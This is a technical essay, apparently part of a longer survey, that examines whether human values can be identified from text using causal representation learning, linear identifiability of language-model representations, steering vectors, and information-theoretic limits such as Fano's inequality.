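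It is hard to think of a real event that would be a perfect intervention on one value. A war may make people care more about security, but it also directly changes their beliefs, what they write about and possibly several other values. A persuasion campaign would probably shift people's conformity from wherever it started, so the old causes of their conformity would still affect it. Asking people to write *as if* they were conformists would change their text but not their values. A group selected for high conformity will also tend to value security highly, because selection does not remove the link between the two values.

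Less can be recovered when the interventions are weaker. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that more general changes between environments can reveal which latent variables influence which. However, each recovered variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", meaning direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. If tradition influences both conformity and security, and conformity influences security, then the variable recovered for conformity may partly reflect tradition.

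*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes another theorem, which shows that linear normal variables can be recovered from contexts that vary enough if there is a reference condition in which the variables do not influence one another. For values, this would be a community where caring about security had no effect on caring about conformity. I know of no such community, and an analyst could not recognise one without already having measured the values.

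Even successful recovery does not fully determine the order of the variables, and it determines each variable only up to a nonlinear rescaling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that one cannot use such a representation to predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but can use it to calculate a suitable measure of how strongly one variable influences another. In their simulations with two latent variables, the model with the right causal structure usually fitted new data best, and it alone came close to the true variables. Researchers working from a corpus could not check for that closeness, because they would not have the true values of the latent variables.

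### Sparse mixing

Some theorists restrict the mixing function instead of using labels or interventions. A common restriction is sparsity, which means that each measurement depends on only a few latent variables.

Sparsity can rule out the rotation of tradition and benevolence, but not with only two measurements. Models A and B each have one zero among their four loadings, so neither is sparser. Now suppose we measure the rates of four kinds of words. Religious words and words about ritual depend only on tradition, while words about helping and words about comforting depend only on benevolence. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes all four rates depend on both coordinates. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees keep the zeros, and these just swap the values or reverse their signs. An analyst who is justified in choosing the sparsest model will therefore find the right axes, even though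 the values are normally distributed.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves a much more general result. Its latent variables are discrete and may influence one another, and a sparse graph links them to measurements of many kinds. Under mild conditions, and apart from exceptional cases of probability zero, the data determine the latent distribution, the links and the influences, leaving only the names of the latent categories undetermined. Because the measurements can be discrete, this theorem is one of the better candidates for text.

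It is hard to find words that depend on so few causes. "Duty" may express conformity, tradition or benevolence, or it may appear because the letter is about import taxes. An analyst who uses a dictionary of value words, such as the one Chen and Ye translated, in effect assumes a sparse graph from the start. With the theorem, the analyst could instead learn the graph from data, but the graph would have to include beliefs, topics and audiences as separate variables, and a word that depends on all of them helps little.

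Partial sparsity allows only partial recovery. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) describes earlier work that combined sparse graphs with conditional independence to recover groups of latent variables, but the variables within each group remained entangled. For values, this kind of recovery might separate the conservation side of the circle from the openness side, but not tradition from conformity.

Sparse relations between the latent variables can also make them recoverable. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) gives a theorem for sequences of observations that recovers the variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one. The theorem requires that no variable have a neighbour that is also linked to all of that variable's other neighbours. If Schwartz's circle were literally a ring of direct links, security would be linked only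 to power and conformity, which are not linked to each other, so the condition would hold. If every value directly affected every other, the condition would fail for every value. Schwartz's map of correlations does not show which of these is right, because values can correlate without a direct link.

### Recovering only a few concepts

An analyst interested in tradition may not need to recover the other latent variables. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) lists Rajendran and colleagues (2024) among several groups who represent concepts as directions in a space of latent variables and recover them as linear subspaces. This is a weaker goal than recovering every variable separately.

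Comparing two collections of letters shows why a narrower aim can be easier. Suppose one collection is general and the other comes from people whose questionnaire answers show a high regard for tradition. If a person's chance of entering the second collection depends only on how much they value tradition, and the letters reveal their writers' profiles exactly, then a letter's relative frequency in the two collections depends only on how much its writer values tradition. We need no labels for benevolence or for the writer's beliefs. The number of extra collections required grows with the number of concepts we care about, not with the number of things that shape a text.

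If readers sort the letters, they have only the text to go by, so they would put the homeowner's letter about the wetland with those of people who care about nature. Sorting by the writers' answers to a questionnaire avoids this problem, but it relies on evidence from outside the text, and the answers may depend on education or a wish to look good as well as on values.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two people who make the same predictions, but use different latent variables, can be sure of translating one person's variable into the other's. Their answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ and two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

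- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature and, given the temperature, the details of well-separated chunks are roughly independent.

The main theorem is that any variable meeting the mediation condition determines any variable meeting the redundancy condition. This is because all the information that the two parts share must pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable is part of that shared information. Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents carry this guarantee, since the other person might use X₁ itself as a latent variable.

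Let X₁ and X₂ be two halves of everything an author has written. The author's values alone are unlikely to be a natural latent, because the halves also share a dialect and favourite phrases, and so remain dependent given the values. But the values need only meet the redundancy condition for the main theorem to apply. If either half alone determines the author's regard for tradition, then any model that explains what the halves have in common must contain that regard in some form.

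The theorem guarantees that a model contains the information about tradition in some form, but not that any single coordinate represents tradition. The twisted model, for example, contains this information because tradition is still a function of its two new coordinates. In the terms used for grades of recovery, the theorem gives recovery as a block. To isolate tradition, we would need two bodies of text that had tradition in common and nothing else.

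The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met, which matters because a single letter rarely reveals much. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. If a writer's appeals to duty behaved like tosses of such a coin, two batches of 1,000 letters would nearly always give the same answer about whether the writer usually appeals to duty.

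However, a stable habit of appealing to duty does not show that a writer values duty. A homeowner who disguised the same motive in every letter would also produce two consistent halves. The redundancy condition rules this case out by assuming that the text determines the value, so the condition is not evidence that writers are sincere.

### Can different values produce the same writing?

Most of these results, apart from those on latent classes and natural latents, require some version of an invertible mixing function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the strictest version, with no noise. As with linear ICA, a single text does not meet this requirement, but word rates over many pages come closer.

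More text removes the noise, but two kinds of people may still write alike, as the conservationist and the homeowner do in their letters to the council. If the homeowner also keeps a diary that mentions the price of the house, their complete writings may distinguish them. But if both write everywhere as they do in public, their profiles produce the same distribution of text and the mixing function is not invertible. Latent-class models tolerate ambiguous single texts, but they also need the types to differ in what they tend to write.

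Slightly imperfect recovery may be good enough. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* calls perfect recovery generally unrealistic for modern models and defines "near-identifiability", in which equivalent representations agree to within a tolerance. But this suits only small errors, and mistaking a homeowner for a conservationist could be a large error even if very few people were like this homeowner.

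### Do corpora vary enough, and in the right things?

Large corpora can easily supply more than the 21 labels that ten values might need. For example, five decades and five communities give 25 combinations. But the theorem also requires the λ vectors to differ in twenty independent directions. If the effects of decade and community add up in these vectors, the combinations differ in at most eight (four for the decades and four for the communities). The same problem arises if social change mostly moves people along one or two axes of Schwartz's circle.

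An analyst can partly test this assumption. In the noise-free version of the model, the frequencies of texts change across labels in as many independent ways as there are independent directions in λ. A corpus with too few such changes could therefore fail the test. Passing it would not show that values are recoverable, because the changes in frequency might have nothing to do with values.

This last problem seems to me the most serious. Suppose religious words fall from four per thousand to two per thousand between two decades. People may care less about tradition, or they may care as much as before but now write for readers who expect a secular style. The theorem on labels excludes the second explanation by requiring the same mixing function in both decades. If the mixing function can change with the label, each decade becomes a separate unlabelled corpus, and we can twist the profiles in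 each one differently.

We could instead treat style, topic and audience as further latent variables, which keeps the mixing function fixed. Labels may then shift style as well as values, as long as they do so in sufficiently independent ways. With ten values and ten other variables, the theorem would require 41 labels. It would also require values and topics to be independent within each label, but people who care about nature presumably write about it more. Even if all these conditions held, we would recover twenty unnamed coordinates and could not tell from them which ten were values.

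*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which applies causal representation learning to the measurement of social concepts in text, similarly argues that researchers must model and neutralise nuisance factors. They cannot expect an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) to isolate the intended concept by itself. One could, for instance, compare letters to the same newspaper about the same kind of dispute across several decades. That would hold topic and audience roughly constant, but style would still change, and the comparison would miss values that such disputes never engage.

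The closest attempt to use labels on real text is *Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* (2025), which applied CEBRA, a method based on nonlinear ICA theory, to text embeddings, with emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. In preliminary experiments, the method produced a low-dimensional space in which the emotions were linearly separable. Training runs from different random starting points gave the same space up to a linear map, which is the kind of recovery the theory predicts.

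The separation of the emotions is weak evidence, since the method had the emotion labels during training. The agreement between runs is more informative, because runs that reached unrelated, distorted solutions would not have agreed. But this agreement shows only that the method finds a stable answer for these embeddings and labels. A linear map can still mix one emotion with another, and if the labels track how a text sounds, a stable space could describe the wording rather than what the writer felt. The paper leaves open how to interpret the label-related dimensions. The same question would arise with value labels, and answering it would require a measure of the writers' values that did not come from their texts.

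## What does a model trained to predict text recover?

CEBRA and the other methods that use labels need an analyst to supply them. The main phase of a language model's training needs no such labels, because it only adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word in a text more probable. Researchers have nevertheless found directions inside such models that track sentiment, writing style and truthfulness, so perhaps prediction alone recovers the variables behind the text. Theorems published since 2020 show that a model's predictions almost completely determine its internal representation of a passage. But if two accounts of the hidden variables imply the same text, they also imply the same predictions, so the representation cannot show which account is true.

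### Same predictions, nearly the same representation

Most language models turn a passage *x* into a vector h(*x*), its representation, and store another vector w(*y*) for each word *y* in the vocabulary. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model then predicts the next word with the softmax formula,

p(*y* | *x*) = exp(h(*x*)·w(*y*)) / Σ exp(h(*x*)·w(*y*′)),

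where the dot is an inner product and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The table shows two models with a vocabulary of three words and their predictions after the same passage.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the passage | (1.10, 0.69) | (1.79, 0.69) |
| Vector for "duty" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Vector for "help" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
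| Vector for "road" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Probabilities of "duty", "help" and "road" | 50%, 33%, 17% | 50%, 33%, 17% |

In the first model, the first coordinate of the representation depends only on how probable "duty" is relative to "road". In the second model, it also rises with the probability of "help". Someone who labelled this coordinate "concern for duty" would be right about the first model but wrong about the second, and could not discover the mistake from the models' predictions.

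Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the representations of two models with the same predictions can differ only by a linear change of this kind, provided that the models meet a diversity condition. Dividing the probability of one word by that of another cancels the sum, so the logarithm of the ratio is the inner product of h(*x*) with the difference between the two word vectors. Two models with the same predictions must therefore agree on every such inner product. If the representation has *n* coordinates and *n* of these differences are linearly independent in each model, this gives *n* linear equations. Their solution is h′(*x*) = Ah(*x*), with the same invertible matrix A for every passage.

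The diversity condition therefore requires *n* + 1 words whose vectors differ in *n* independent directions. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,097 such words, and modern models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. Roeder and colleagues argue that word vectors that start from random numbers satisfy the condition with probability one. They also show that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the softmax form.

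None of this conflicts with nonlinear ICA having infinitely many solutions, because the theorem compares models with one another, not with the process that produced the text. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *All or None* that their analysis of such models needs no unobserved variables. Leaving those variables out also limits what the analysis can show. The original and twisted profiles of tradition and benevolence imply the same corpus, so a perfect predictor would have the same representation under either, up to a linear map.

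Under the diversity condition, h(*x*) contains no information beyond the odds of the next word. Suppose a sermon and a letter about the wetland both break off at "The council will meet on". In both cases, the next word is probably a day of the week. To the extent that the odds agree, so do the representations, however much the writers' values differ.

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow models of different sizes. The linear relation then covers only the part of the representation that affects the predictions. If every word vector in the example had a third coordinate of zero, the third coordinate of h(*x*) could hold either the writer's value profile or random noise without changing the predictions.

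They also prove that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose we follow a passage with a question, such as whether the passage is in English. If a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation of the passage alone, can reproduce the model's answer, then a linear probe can do so in every model with the same predictions. This holds provided that the property involves only the part of the representation that affects predictions. We could also ask whether the writer respects tradition, but the probe would recover the model's answer, which may be wrong about the writer.

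Real models only approximate these conditions. The softmax formula gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability, although many sequences never occur, so Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that such models cannot match real text exactly. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* also describes a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues, who showed that two models can make very similar predictions, by the standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and still have dissimilar representations. This can happen with rare words. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this difference produces a divergence of only about 0.000006. But the log odds of that word differ by 6.9, and the representation depends on log odds.

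### A theorem about concepts

Linking the representation to hidden variables requires a model of how text arises. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts generates both the passage *x* and the next word *y*:

p(*x*, *y*) = Σ p(*x* | *c*) p(*y* | *c*) p(*c*).

Here *c* is one complete configuration of the concepts, and the sum runs over all configurations. The concepts may influence one another in any pattern without loops, and different configurations may produce the same text. Both features suit language better than the continuous, invertible mixing that most theorems on latent variables require.

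In the formula, the next word must be independent of the passage given *c*, which is the mediation condition that Wentworth and Lorell place on natural latents. So *c* has to include everything in the passage that helps to predict the next word, such as the grammar of the sentence, the topic, and whether a quotation is still open. That is more than the word "concept" suggests, and values could be only a small part of it.

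The theorem states that

h(*x*) = A log p(*c* | *x*) + b − error,

where log p(*c* | *x*) lists the log probability of every configuration given the passage, A is an unknown matrix and b is a constant vector. If the error is small, the representation is a linear mixture of the log probabilities that an ideally informed reader would assign to the concepts.

The derivation rests on Bayes' rule, which gives, for every configuration that could have produced the passage and the word,

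log p(*y* | *x*) = log p(*c* | *x*) + log p(*y* | *c*) − log p(*c* | *x*, *y*).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over the configurations, weighting each by its probability given the word *y* alone. They then subtract the same equation for a reference word to remove the softmax sum, and use the diversity condition to solve for h(*x*). The three terms on the right-hand side become the linear term, the constant and the error.

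The size of the error depends partly on ε, the probability that the most likely configuration is wrong even for someone who knows both the passage and the next word. To show that the error vanishes as ε approaches zero, Liu and colleagues add two conditions on the words used in the derivation:

- Total variation: the distribution of concepts given one of these words must be close to the distribution given the reference word, and the distance between them must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
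- Coverage: after a given passage, replacing one of these words with the reference word must change the log probability of any configuration by at most δ, which must also approach zero.

A small example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose the only concept is whether the writer is duty-minded, and half of all writers are. The next word is either "duty" or "road". Duty-minded writers choose "duty" 80 per cent of the time, and the others 20 per cent. The representation needs only one coordinate, which can be the log odds of "duty" against "road". The theorem's linear term is then 0.6 times the log odds that the writer is duty-minded, and the constant is zero.

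| Probability that the writer is duty-minded, given the passage | Linear term | Actual log odds of "duty" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 2.76 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 99.9% | 4.14 | 1.38 | 2.76 |

The error grows as the passage reveals more about the writer. Even someone who is certainly duty-minded writes "road" a fifth of the time, so the odds of "duty" level off at 4 to 1 while the linear term keeps rising. The representation still ranks the passages correctly, but it is not a linear function of the log probabilities.

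This example violates both extra conditions, but the approximation would still fail if it met them. If duty-minded writers choose "duty" 51 per cent of the time and the others 49 per cent, the error in the 99 per cent row falls to 0.05, but the actual log odds fall to 0.04, which is less than the error. In general, by Bayes' rule, the coverage condition forces the odds between the chosen words to be nearly the same under every configuration, and therefore after every passage. With δ = 0.1, the odds could vary between passages by a factor of at most 1.22. The error is therefore small only when the concepts hardly affect the choice between those words. Liu and colleagues treat the case ε = 0 as exact, but the formula then generally contains the logarithm of zero.

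The equation with its error term is therefore more secure than the claim that the error is negligible. Liu and colleagues try to check the conditions on real representations, using the outputs of 27 linear probes as a proxy for concept probabilities. They estimate total-variation distances of 0.08 to 0.29, but their proxy for ε is about 0.75, and the theorem requires a value near zero. The product of the distance and |log ε| stays below 0.09 largely because |log 0.75| is small. With the same distances and ε = 0.01, the largest product would be 1.35.

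### Experiments on simulated and real models

The case for a roughly linear relation therefore depends on experiments. In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated up to eight binary concepts that influenced one another, produced binary observations from them, hid one observation and trained a network to predict it from the rest. A linear classifier could then identify the concepts from the network's representation. The classifier became more accurate as the number of observations grew, because more observations provided more information about the concepts. The result held for both sparse and denser patterns of influence.

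Nobody knows the true concepts behind real text, so for language models the researchers tested a consequence of the theorem. They took 27 contrasts between words from earlier work, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", "Austria" and "Vienna", or "April" and "avril". For each contrast, they computed the average difference between the two sides' representations and trained a linear classifier to tell the sides apart. If each concept has its own direction, each classifier should line up with the average difference for its own contrast and much less with those for the other contrasts.

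They found this pattern in Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion, and Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. In further tests on Pythia and Llama-2, the pattern persisted when they computed the differences from half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half, and it was stronger than with shuffled labels. This is decent evidence that simple contrasts between words have their own directions, but weaker evidence for the theorem, since such directions could exist without being log probabilities of anything that generated the text.

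They also tested how well concepts emerge without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. For each contrast, they found the feature that best matched the classifier's score. On the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the average correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 across four types of autoencoder, where 1 would mean perfect recovery. With the best type, the correlation was 0.64 for male and female words and 0.51 for things and their parts. The highest correlation, 0.995 for pronouns and their possessives, comes from only four word pairs, so with that many features to choose from, much of it may be due to chance.

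### From concepts to values

Even a perfect approximation would capture only the probability of concepts given a passage. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who would write the letter about the wetland care about wildlife and the rest care about house prices. The representation of the letter would reflect those proportions, whichever of the two its actual writer cared about.

The theorem also takes the list of concepts as given. Suppose tradition and benevolence are each high or low, independently and with equal probability. A rival account keeps tradition but replaces benevolence with "balance", which is high when tradition and benevolence are both high or both low. Tradition and balance are also independent and equally likely to be high or low, and they describe the same four types of writer. Suppose that, after a given passage, the probabilities are 60 per cent for both tradition and benevolence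 high, 20 per cent for tradition only, 15 per cent for benevolence only and 5 per cent for neither. The writer then has a 75 per cent probability of high benevolence on the first account and a 65 per cent probability of high balance on the second.

The theorem holds for both accounts, with the same four probabilities and the same matrix A, because only the names of the configurations differ. This relabelling is a discrete counterpart of the twist, and the theorem would also hold under any other relabelling.

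Someone with the right list would still need to undo the mixing. The matrix A has one column for each configuration. Ten high-or-low values and two other binary concepts make 4,096 configurations, and thirty binary concepts make more than a billion. With that many configurations, a representation with a few thousand coordinates compresses the probabilities, and in general no linear map can recover them all.

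Labelled examples can locate a direction without knowledge of A. This works well for grammar, because "accept" and "accepts" differ in one known respect. Liu and colleagues added eight contrasts closer to values, including good and bad, authentic and fake, and dangerous and harmless, and found the same pattern in Pythia models. But these contrasts concern the meanings of words. Two people who disagree about whether the wetland is dangerous or harmless may value safety equally.

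A value mentioned in a passage may also belong to someone other than its writer. When a historian quotes a sermon on obedience, the next word depends on what the preacher would say, so a good predictor has to track the preacher's values and may have little need to track the historian's. The same is true when a novelist writes a villain's speech. A probe trained on passages that readers have labelled "tradition" could therefore find a direction for talk about tradition, regardless of who holds the value. Distinguishing this from a direction for the writers' own values would again require a measure of those values from outside their texts.

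The theorem covers only the network's last layer, which is used to predict the next word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear directions for concepts often appear in the middle layers and sometimes fade before the last. A lasting trait of the writer would help predict many later words, so it seems more likely to show up in the middle layers.

In 2023 researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, took text embeddings from an OpenAI model and, without using labels, computed their leading principal component, the single direction along which the embeddings varied most. In a test of judgements about utility, they used this component to pick the more pleasant of two short scenarios. It matched people's judgements 73.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

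The result did not show that the model had recovered anyone's utility function. A principal component depends on which texts the analyst includes, and scenarios written to differ in pleasantness tend to produce an axis of pleasantness. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so someone has to decide which end is pleasant. And people can agree that a ruined holiday is unpleasant while differing widely in what they would give up to avoid it.

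### Agreement between training runs

Finding the same direction for tradition in several separately trained models is not enough to show that the direction matches a variable that generated the text. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* distinguishes two properties. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs reach the same representation, up to some simple transformation and a tolerance. Structural identifiability means that the representation they reach matches the variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the other way around.

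Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why. Let *y* = *x*², with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, every least-squares fit gives the line *y* = *x* − 1/6. The fits agree, but they all predict about −0.17 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 0.

For language models, the evidence concerns agreement between training runs. The paper compares two separately trained copies of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and measures the average mismatch between their representations as a share of the diameter of the representation space. The mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of the coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the mismatch after a linear map was much smaller, at 0.036. The Pythia models therefore agree roughly as Roeder and colleagues'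 theorem predicts, but with a mismatch of 13 per cent of the diameter, there could still be real differences between them.

Linear ICA can remove some of the remaining ambiguity without matching the runs to each other. For the Pythia pair, it reduced the mismatch from 0.219 to 0.202, about a quarter of the reduction the best rotation achieved. The paper also extends the theory to the middle layers, where runs should agree up to a rotation if the later layers barely stretch or shrink distances. The researchers concede that this condition is hard to test.

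The evidence that recovered variables match the true ones comes from images. On four image datasets with known factors, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average score for how well each coordinate isolated one factor from 0.39 to 0.65 out of 1. On microscope images of cells, adding ICA also helped separate biological effects from differences between batches. The supporting theorem assumes independent, non-normal hidden variables, perfect reconstruction of the data, and a generating process that nearly preserves distances. Text seems unlikely to meet the last condition, since deleting the word "not" barely changes a text but can reverse the attitude it expresses.

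If ten language models shared a direction for tradition, it would most likely be because they had learned the same pattern in how people write about tradition, whether or not that pattern reflected what the writers value.

### Steering vectors

Some researchers test a direction by changing the model's activations (the numbers inside the network). They record the activations for prompts that display a trait and for prompts that lack it, then compute the average difference. They add this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. If the text becomes more polite, adding the vector affects politeness, but this does not necessarily mean that the vector represents politeness.

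Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the conclusion does not follow. For small interventions, adding a vector *v* to the model's activations changes the scores it gives to possible next words by approximately J*v*, where each entry of the matrix J is the sensitivity of one score to one activation. If another vector *u* has no effect, so that J*u* = 0, then *v* plus any multiple of *u* produces the same output as *v*.

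The argument works only if some vector has no effect after any prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. The diversity condition rules this out in the last layer, because adding any vector there changes the odds of some word. Whether the middle layers contain such a vector has to be tested. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that a Llama model's activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, vary noticeably in only about 60 directions. But they used 200 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 199 directions. Adding a vector in a direction where activations rarely vary may also still change the output.

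Their behavioural tests are more direct. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Classifier ratings of the resulting text differed by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. Steering vectors from two different extraction methods also produced similar ratings, even when they pointed in largely opposite directions. That could mean that many vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector changed the ratings much.

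Other results from the same experiments fit the argument less well. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations on some prompts. On Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed the next-word scores by 41 to 118 units, depending on the trait, while steering itself had changed them by 44 to 113. The vectors were therefore often interchangeable for a classifier that rates one trait, but they were not observationally equivalent, since the full next-word predictions differed.

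The same doubt would apply to a steering vector for tradition, because a classifier that detects traditional language could not show which of many vectors was the right one. Even a unique vector would describe how the model's text changes when someone alters the model. People's writing might change differently if they came to care more about tradition.

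## How much of what writers value never reaches the page?

Twists and relabellings make it uncertain which variables lie behind a corpus. Even a reader who had the right variables and knew exactly how they shape text could still misjudge a writer, because a page may contain too little information about the person who wrote it. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) calculates a limit of this kind for a related problem, recovering what a speaker means from the words alone. The limit applies to any reader or program, however much text it has learned from.

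### A ceiling on guessing what someone means

In one model of communication, a speaker intends a meaning and chooses an utterance to convey it in a particular context. The context is everything apart from the current utterance, including who is speaking and what they said before. A listener who shares the context can use it to work out the meaning, but a program that receives only the utterance cannot.

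A choice between ten equally likely options has log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Let H(M | U) be the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once we know the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

Some of the uncertainty that words leave remains even for a listener who knows the context, and knowing the context would remove the rest. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first part is small, because people usually understand each other, so most of what the words leave open depends on context.

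To turn uncertainty into a limit on accuracy, suppose a reader picks one of K possible meanings and is right with probability *p*. Someone who knows the true meaning could tell the reader in two steps. Confirming or rejecting the guess takes at most H₂(*p*) bits on average, where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. If the guess was wrong, naming the right one of the other K − 1 meanings takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The two steps remove all the reader's uncertainty, so

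H(M | U) ≤ H₂(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(K − 1).

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It also applies to language models, because a model's internal representation of an utterance cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does.

Suppose a writer's most important value is equally likely to be any of Schwartz's ten, and a text leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which it is. Fano's inequality then implies that no reader can name the right value more than about 66 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the most uncertainty the inequality allows is 0.92 + 0.34 × 3.17, or about 2.0 bits, and at any higher accuracy it would allow less than 2.

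Readers will often do much worse than 66 per cent, which they can reach only if one value always has that probability and the other nine are equally unlikely. If the text instead narrows the choice to four equally likely values, 2 bits of uncertainty still remain, but the best guess is right only a quarter of the time.

| Uncertainty about the top value | Highest accuracy that Fano's inequality allows | Best accuracy if the remaining values are equally likely |
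|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% | 100% (one value remains) |
| 1 bit | 86% | 50% (two values) |
| 2 bits | 66% | 25% (four values) |
| 3 bits | 35% | 12.5% (eight values) |
| 3.32 bits | 10% | 10% (all ten values) |

### Artificial languages, missing pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 words. Ten words have fixed meanings. Each of the other five could have any of the ten meanings on its own, but has exactly one in each context. The languages differ in how often speakers use the fixed words, from never to always. If speakers use them 40 per cent of the time, a word leaves about 2 bits of uncertainty about its meaning, and the ceiling is again 66 per cent. Even someone who had learned that language perfectly would be right only 46 per cent of the time, always for the fixed words and one time in ten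 for the rest. Cheng and Cotterell's trained networks stayed below the ceiling in all six languages, consistent with the proof.

To test real language, they used Mandarin, where speakers can drop a pronoun if the listener can work it out. For example, a television character who has just had dinner with a friend can ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?". Of 904,996 subtitles that should contain exactly one pronoun, 20.3 per cent leave it out. The researchers trained small networks to pick the intended pronoun from a list of 12, using the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the models had also learned from images. No model exceeded the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. The models did little better than the 0.85 scored by a simple rule, which reads the pronoun if there is one and otherwise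 guesses "I".

The models could in principle exceed the ceiling. Its calculation distinguishes only 13 kinds of subtitle, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, whereas the models also had access to the other words, which might have helped. The comparison with the simple rule is more informative, because it suggests that the rest of a subtitle seldom reveals which pronoun is missing. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might do better. The models were also given only one subtitle at a time, although the previous few might have shown who was talking to whom.

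Colours need a different method because nobody can name an exact shade. Cheng and Cotterell count a guess as correct if it falls within a tolerance ε of the true colour. They choose reference points at least 2ε apart and replace each colour with the nearest one, so guessing a colour becomes choosing from a list. Their proof assumes that a guess within ε of the true colour always has the same nearest reference point as the true colour.

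This assumption fails for meanings about halfway between reference points. With reference points at 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, a true value of 0.49 and a guess of 0.51 differ by only 0.02 but have different nearest reference points. The error can make the ceiling far too low. Suppose the reference points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and four equally likely meanings lie close to its centre, each nearest to a different corner. If the words don't indicate which meaning is intended, the method sets a ceiling of 25 per cent, even though a guess at the centre is always within the tolerance.

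The colour experiment used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which a speaker described one of three colour chips and a listener clicked on it. With a tolerance of 0.2, on a scale where each of three colour coordinates runs from 0 to 1, the calculated ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it. Because of the gap in the proof, 0.70 is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. The task is hard without the chips because a description like "darkish red" may identify one chip out of three but fits many shades.

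### From what a writer means to what a writer values

Fano's inequality holds for any hidden quantity, so we can replace the meaning with the writer's most important value, and the utterance with everything the writer has written. Cheng and Cotterell do not take this step, and their assumption that context removes most of the uncertainty is much less plausible for values. People choose their words to convey what they mean, and only sometimes to convey what they care about. A town council can understand that someone opposes a road through a wetland without learning why.

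Consider 100 identical letters to the council about a planned road, 90 from people who care about wildlife and 10 from people who care about house prices. The wording leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each writer's motive. Suppose all 10 writers who care about house prices own houses near the road, as do 10 of those who care about wildlife. A reader who looks up the addresses can be sure about the other 80 writers, but has 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the 20 homeowners. The average across all 100 writers falls to 0.2 bits. In this case context resolves 0.27 of the 0.47 bits, and the letters and addresses alone cannot resolve the remaining 0.2.

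More writing by the same person can help a great deal. Suppose each text points to the writer's top value 66 per cent of the time and otherwise to one of the other nine values, each equally often. If the texts are independent given the writer's top value, choosing the most common result is right 66 per cent of the time with one text, 80 per cent with three and 93 per cent with five. With enough texts, almost no uncertainty would remain, though one writer's texts are rarely that independent.

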